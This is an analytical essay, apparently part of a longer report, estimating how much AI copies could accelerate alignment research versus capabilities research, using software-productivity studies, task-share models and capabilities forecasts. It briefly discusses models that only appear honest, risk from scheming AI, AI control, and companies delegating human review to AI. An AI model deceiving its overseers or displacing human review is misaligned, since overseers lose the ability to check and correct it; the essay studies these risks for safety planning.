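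By April 2026, ten months after the announcement, developers were each submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. That increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company over the period. The study's main estimate is an increase of 1.46 times, which comes from comparing each developer's output before and after they took up AI, relative to colleagues in the same month.

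The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The human step did not hold up the extra work, however. About 85% of pull requests still merged, compared with 91% before. What changed was the reviewing:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
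| A human review with written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

By these figures, the number of pull requests that received written human comments rose only about 1.7-fold (3.1 × 21/39). If the company had merged only those pull requests, its output would have risen by roughly the same factor.

Skipping the comments did no obvious harm. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and fixes did not become more common after AI-written changes. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and do not show how easy the code will be to maintain. An alignment team that reviewed less would find it even harder to tell whether it was missing problems, because a model that only appears honest does not crash the way faulty code can.

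*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that AI tools increased coding far more than releases, which are versions packaged for others to use. The study matched more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub who took up AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers recorded 180% more changes to their code, worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. With agents that work alongside the developer, they wrote 741% more lines of code but published only 20% more releases.

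Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The extra apps may have been poor, or users may not have had time to find them.

The estimated elasticity of substitution between AI output and the human effort at the next stage is 0.25. In the two-input formula from the discussion of experiment compute, with equal weights and fixed human effort, unlimited AI output would raise the result of a stage by only 26%. This limit is much tighter than the one implied by the elasticity of 0.5 in Jones's example.

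Both studies concern software, and Demirer and colleagues caution that their figures may not apply elsewhere. Alignment research differs in ways that could make it depend either less or more on people. An alignment method needs no mass market, since it is useful as soon as one developer adopts it. But programmers can often tell whether code works by running it, while alignment researchers may disagree about what an experiment showed. Under the same pressure, the company in one study let more work through with less human attention, while in the other study much of the work never reached a release.

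### Is the human share shrinking?

The strongest objection is that people's share of the tasks is not fixed. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The figure is self-reported, relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and covers AI research in general, not alignment specifically.

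According to Tadepalli, the task list behind Anthropic's measurements has 378 categories, weighted by staff time. The company published only totals, so outsiders cannot see whether the remaining tasks include choosing problems and judging results. People also still supervise the work that Claude leads. Even if that work, 26% of the total, took no human time and everything else went on as before, a sequential project could speed up by a factor of at most 1.35 (1/0.74). If the share of work Claude leads keeps growing at roughly the same pace, this limit will soon be out of date.

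Tadepalli's model shows what a shrinking human share could achieve. Suppose copies supply unlimited labour on every task they can do, and people do the rest. Relative to people working alone, research output can then reach at most

(share of tasks that only people can do)^(−1/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With a tenth of the tasks left to people, the ceiling depends heavily on σ:

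| σ | Ceiling on research output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 100 |
| 0.61 | about 370 |
| 0.83 | about 760,000 |

A σ of 0 means every result needs a fixed amount of human work, as with the single researcher. Tadepalli uses a baseline of 0.61 and considers anything from 0 to 0.83 possible.

Tadepalli estimates how fast the human-only share falls by using the time horizon measured by the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. Using the lengths of 96 METR tasks, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon removes about 60% of the work that only people can do. One doubling would therefore cut a human share of 10% to 4% and, at his baseline σ, raise the ceiling about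 tenfold. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, according to METR's figures, though Tadepalli attributes only 46% of the growth to better software and the rest to more compute.

Tadepalli's simulations suggest that human tasks would rarely be the main obstacle. The human bottleneck eased more slowly than AI labour became cheaper to run in only 20% of cases. This seriously challenges the view that a fixed human share will cap research at ten times its present speed. In this model, people could keep some tasks forever and research could still accelerate, as long as those tasks shrank fast enough.

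The model sorts tasks by length alone, which suits software better than alignment. A researcher might need only an afternoon to decide whether a benchmark really measures honesty, so by length AI should already be doing that task. People still do it because nobody has a reliable way to tell whether a copy's answer is right, and a longer time horizon does not provide one. Approval is another exception, because a company can hand it to AI at any time, as the software company did with much of its code review. Doing so would raise the company's output immediately, but whether its models would be any better aligned depends on how good the copies' judgement is, which the human share of tasks does not measure.

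## How much alignment progress fits in a fixed period

Alignment research has deadlines. A method for making a model honest does little good if it arrives after the developer has released the model, or after the model has helped build its successor. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, describes a deadline at each stage of AI development, by which people need to have made sure the systems they build in the next stage won't destroy humanity. The essay presents automated alignment research as valuable largely because it allows more safety progress before each deadline.

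The same copies can also speed up capabilities research, which brings the deadline closer. Suppose a dangerous system is T months away at today's pace. If copies speed up capabilities research by a factor s_c and alignment research by a factor s_a, the system arrives after T/s_c months. The alignment research done by then, measured in months of work at today's pace, is

T × s_a / s_c

Let T be 24 months. If both fields speed up tenfold, the system arrives in about ten weeks, and alignment researchers have done 24 months' worth of work, the same amount as they would have done without copies. If capabilities research speeds up threefold and alignment research only 1.6-fold, the system arrives in eight months, with 12.8 months' worth of alignment work done. Alignment research is then faster than it would be without copies, but only about half as much of it is done before the system arrives.

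### The limits combined

How large s_a could be depends on all the limits discussed so far. The illustration below applies them in turn to a hundredfold rise in research labour. Its parameters are invented because nobody has measured them for alignment research.

Duplication comes first and reduces the extra labour to 100^λ. The two-input formula then combines this labour with a fixed amount of experiment compute to give a rate of research R. Finally, a share u of the project's original time cannot shrink, however much labour or compute the developer adds. It might consist of people deciding whether a result is good enough to act on, or of tests that take days to run. As in Amdahl's law, the speed-up is then

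1 / (u + (1 − u)/R)

| | Cautious case | Favourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.9 |
| Effective labour | 15.8 | 63 |
| Substitution and weight on compute | σ = 0.5, weight 0.5 | σ = 1, weight 0.2 |
| Rate of research R | 1.9 | 28 |
| Time that cannot shrink | 20% | 2% |
| Speed-up | 1.6 | 18 |

In six calendar months, the developer gets under ten months' worth of alignment research in the cautious case and nine years' worth in the favourable one. The favourable case yields about eleven times as much, even though both start with the same labour.

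The next table shows which assumptions matter most. Each of the first four rows replaces one value with its value from the other case. The last two rows add resources.

| Change | Cautious case (1.60) | Favourable case (18) |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 1.65 | 7.8 |
| σ | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| Weight on compute | 2.5 | 7.0 |
| Time that cannot shrink | 1.85 | 4.4 |
| Four times the experiment compute | 3.1 | 21 |
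| Ten times as many copies again | 1.65 | 37 |

In the cautious case, experiment compute is the main limit. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, R cannot exceed 2 without more compute, however many copies the developer runs. This caps the speed-up at 1.67, and the developer has already reached 1.60. Better coordination among the copies barely helps, because it only adds to labour that is already waiting for compute. Quadrupling the compute nearly doubles the speed-up.

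Relaxing one limit can make another more important. If the share of time that cannot be shortened falls from 20% to 2%, the cautious speed-up rises only to 1.85. But if the developer has already quadrupled its compute, the same reduction raises the speed-up from 3.1 to 5.8.

In the favourable case, the speed-up depends most on σ and the share of research time that cannot shrink. Changing either one to its cautious value cuts the speed-up to 4.4. Once research runs 18 times as fast, the 2% of the original time that cannot shrink makes up 36% of the remaining time. Extra copies are still very useful here, but even unlimited copies could not raise the speed-up above 50.

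The calculation treats the limits as independent, which they probably aren't. For example, a larger team may need more human decisions, so λ and u could worsen together. The calculation also covers only one project from start to finish. If people review one project while the copies work on the next, the developer can complete more projects per month than the calculation implies, although no single project finishes sooner.

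### Would alignment speed up more than capabilities?

The best argument that alignment research would speed up more than capabilities research is that it depends less on compute. Many alignment experiments need little compute, and some theoretical work needs no experiments at all, whereas it is hard to make a model more capable without training it. Suppose both fields have the cautious values, except that compute has a weight of 0.2 in alignment research. A hundredfold rise in labour then speeds up alignment 2.5-fold and capabilities 1.6-fold. If a dangerous system would have been 24 months away without the speedup, researchers do about 37 months' worth of alignment work before it arrives.

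Alignment research may also have an end point, whereas capabilities researchers would always need the next improvement. Alignment researchers could stop replacing their methods if they found one that kept working as models grew more capable, but nobody knows whether such a method exists.

The advantage from compute shrinks if alignment researchers have to work on frontier models, and it can disappear if a larger share of their work is serial than in capabilities research. Soares's long chunks of theoretical work would be an extreme case of serial work. If half of the time in alignment research cannot be shortened, compared with a fifth in capabilities research, alignment's speed-up falls from 2.5-fold to 1.6-fold, the same as for capabilities.

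Alignment also has weaker feedback. Wehner's *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will reach a tenfold speed-up before safety research does, mainly for this reason. Wehner compared five areas of safety research with five areas of capabilities research on seven factors, scoring each from 1 to 10, with higher scores for areas that are easier to speed up. The scores combine Wehner's own judgement with ratings from three AI models. Averaging them within each group gives:

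| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Limited by labour more than by compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Low risk from scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Weighted average | | 5.2 | 6.5 |

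Safety's advantage in compute almost cancels its disadvantage in feedback, so the smaller factors largely decide the outcome. The weight on compute would have to rise from 2.5 to about 5.4 to make the two averages equal. If we assume the copies are honest and leave out the risk from scheming AI, the gap narrows from 1.2 points to 0.9.

The averages also don't show that the groups overlap. Tests for dangerous capabilities score 5.9 and AI control (using AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy) scores 5.8, both higher than improvements to pre-training at 5.4. Agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model act as an agent, scores highest at 7.4, and alignment theory scores lowest at 4.0.

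Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and warns that it is sensitive to the weights. More importantly, the method leaves out how well each kind of work can be divided among many copies and where it has to wait for people. So a high score means that AI can help with an area, but not that a thousand copies would help much more than ten.

Two imagined futures show why it could matter whether AI speeds up capabilities or alignment research first. In one, AI speeds up capabilities research tenfold in 2030, but alignment research needs new concepts and does not speed up much until 2032. In those two years, capabilities research would advance as much as it would have in about 20 years at the old pace. In the other, AI labour solves central problems in alignment theory and interpretability in 2030, while capabilities research still depends on building up compute and does not speed up much until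 2032. The second future is much safer, even though AI is just as useful to researchers overall.

Speeding up alignment and capabilities research equally may not be enough if alignment starts out behind. Suppose that at today's pace, capabilities researchers need 10 more years to build a dangerous system, and alignment researchers need 15 to learn how to make it safe. If AI copies speed up both fields tenfold, the dangerous system arrives after one year, but the alignment work is finished after 18 months. To finish first, alignment research would have to speed up more than 1.5 times as much as capabilities research.

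A developer could arrange this by moving copies from capabilities research to alignment research. But several developers may well learn to automate research at about the same time, and one acting alone would not stop the others from building the system. Companies could already have moved more people to alignment but haven't, which is some evidence about how they will assign copies.

Equal speed-ups do help in one way, by shortening the lag in calendar time. In the example, the lag falls from five years to six months, and a six-month pause in capabilities research is much easier to arrange than a five-year one.

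### How fast capabilities could move

The forecasts of s_c mostly concern the period after AI has fully automated AI research. Davidson and Houlden of Forethought estimate a chance of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, would then fit into less than one year. They give about a 40% chance to more than three years of progress in four months, and about 20% to more than ten years of progress in one year. To keep pace in the first scenario, alignment research would have to speed up more than threefold, but in the cautious case above it speeds up only 1.6-fold.

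They assume that the developer adds no compute after full automation and never pauses to help people understand what is happening or to make sure that development is safe. The first assumption probably makes their forecast too slow. The second means that they are forecasting how fast a developer could go, which may be much faster than a careful developer would go.

In the simulation, each doubling of software quality takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, where p measures how strongly extra copies speed up research and r is the return to software research. At the middle values, p = 0.3 and r = 1.2, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last. Progress therefore accelerates very little at first, and r falls as software approaches its limits, so most of the gain has to come from the initial jump when AI takes over the research.

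The estimate of 60% depends heavily on the size of that jump. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so fitting three years of progress into one year with fixed compute requires software research to run six times as fast as before. Their range for the jump is 2 to 32, with each doubling equally likely. On its own, this distribution gives a 60% chance that the jump is more than sixfold.

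One of their methods for estimating the jump separates the number of copies from how fast they think, using the earlier scenario of 30 copies per researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. If λ is 0.6 and labour and compute are equally important, the extra copies speed up software research 2.8-fold and the faster thinking speeds it up 5.5-fold, or about 15-fold together. Adding 900 copies per researcher at human speed instead would speed it up only 7.7-fold.

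A longer acceleration is possible if the returns to research stay high. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that the pace of AI progress could rise tenfold within about 18 months of full automation. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. In their calculation, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. They leave out shortages of compute and data.

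The calculation uses a λ of 1.40, although duplicated work should keep λ below 1. If λ is 0.6 and the ratio of λ to β stays the same, the tenfold rise takes about three years. Past growth rates are consistent with both values of λ, but the lower one doubles the time that alignment researchers have.

AI does not yet seem to be speeding up its own development enough to start such an acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) asks whether progress would keep accelerating if staff, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing. Its condition multiplies three quantities:

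- how much algorithms improve when research effort grows
- how much research effort grows when models become more capable
- how much more capable models become when algorithms improve

Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three quantities is above 1. The paper estimates the first at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, so the second must be at least 0.15. This means each additional point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, must raise research productivity by at least about 15%.

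The paper's rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff more recently reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude. That is 9% per point, compounded over 16 points, though the fourfold figure is very likely too high, according to the paper. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have required about a ninefold gain.

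This is only modestly reassuring, because the deadline for alignment work could still come soon. The gain per point is probably rising, and capabilities can keep improving quickly without a self-sustaining acceleration because companies keep buying chips and hiring people.

An acceleration might also be limited to tasks whose results are easy to check. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes this as more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. Work on alignment problems with a reliable score might then speed up along with coding and mathematics, while conceptual work continued at its old pace. Chan and colleagues point out that in largely digital fields such as cybersecurity, risks and protections could both develop at the speed of AI. Alignment experiments are also digital, but deciding whether to trust their results may not happen at that speed.

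### Pausing capabilities while copies work on alignment

Suppose a cautious developer is several months ahead of its competitors. It can keep that lead as long as it moves as fast as they do and none of its technology leaks. Once the next advance would be too dangerous, it stops capabilities research and puts all its AI copies to work on alignment. It then has roughly the length of its lead before someone else reaches the same point.

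A developer could get an enormous amount of labour out of even a short lead. In an earlier example, a developer that could produce 20 million tokens a second had the labour of 200,000 people, but each copy thought at half human speed. If ten copies could split one researcher's thinking, so that each wrote only a tenth of the tokens, the developer would have 40,000 teams that each thought five times as fast as a person. Working 168 hours a week instead of 40, each team would do 21 months of one person's work in a calendar month.

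In a three-month lead, each team could complete a line of thought that would take a person just over five years. That is enough for one of Soares's five-year chunks but far too little for a 25-year one. The example is optimistic because nobody has shown that ten copies can divide a line of thought this neatly. The number of tokens needed to match a researcher is also a guess.

The same limits still apply to the developer's labour. The following table uses the earlier calculation to show how much alignment research, measured at today's pace, the developer would get from a six-month lead, and what it would gain from more time or resources.

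| | Cautious case | Favourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 9.6 months | 9 years |
| Nine months | 14 months | 13.5 years |
| Six months, four times the experiment compute | 18 months | 10.6 years |
| Six months, ten times as many copies | 9.9 months | 18.7 years |

Quadrupling experiment compute adds as much progress as 5.5 extra months would in the cautious case, and about one extra month in the favourable case. Running ten times as many copies adds less than a week's progress in the cautious case but 6.5 months' in the favourable case, where more copies are the better use of the chips that capabilities research no longer needs. A developer that had never measured how its alignment research responds to labour and compute would not know which to choose, and would have to use part of its lead to find out.

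If alignment research had a quarter of the company's compute, pausing capabilities research could quadruple it. If the share were 5%, the increase could be 20-fold. In the cautious case, alignment research would then go 4.1 times as fast, so six months would produce about two years' worth of it. This assumes that alignment researchers have enough good experiments ready to run. Preparation before the pause matters because copies can start at once on a well-defined problem but may spend weeks on a vague one.

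Extra months are useful in both cases, because they allow proportionally more of every kind of work, including the steps that cannot be sped up. Very short pauses are the exception, because the calculation spreads fixed waits evenly over a project, while real waits come in blocks. Chan and colleagues note that a frontier training run can take three months or more, so a two-month lead is too short for even one full-size test.

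If a competitor steals the model, the developer loses its whole lead at once and has helped a less cautious group catch up. Keeping the model private protects its secrets, but the developer may need the income from releasing it to pay for the next training run. The developer also has to recognise when to stop training more capable models. Stopping too late could be disastrous, but if it stops early, it has to do the alignment research with weaker copies.

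Slowing capabilities research avoids some of these problems, because nobody has to pick the right moment for a complete halt. Wehner suggests that a company could reserve each new model for safety research for its first month, before using it to improve capabilities. That month would yield 1.6 months' worth of alignment research in the cautious case and 18 months' worth in the favourable one.

Governments could also limit how far capabilities may advance within a given period, which is one of several options Chan and colleagues put to policymakers. In the example at the start of this section, capabilities research sped up threefold, leaving time for only 12.8 months' worth of alignment work. If a limit held capabilities progress to today's pace while alignment research still ran 1.6 times as fast, researchers would complete 38 months' worth before the dangerous system arrived. In the favourable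 case, where alignment research runs 18 times as fast, the same limit would raise the total from 12 years' worth to 36.
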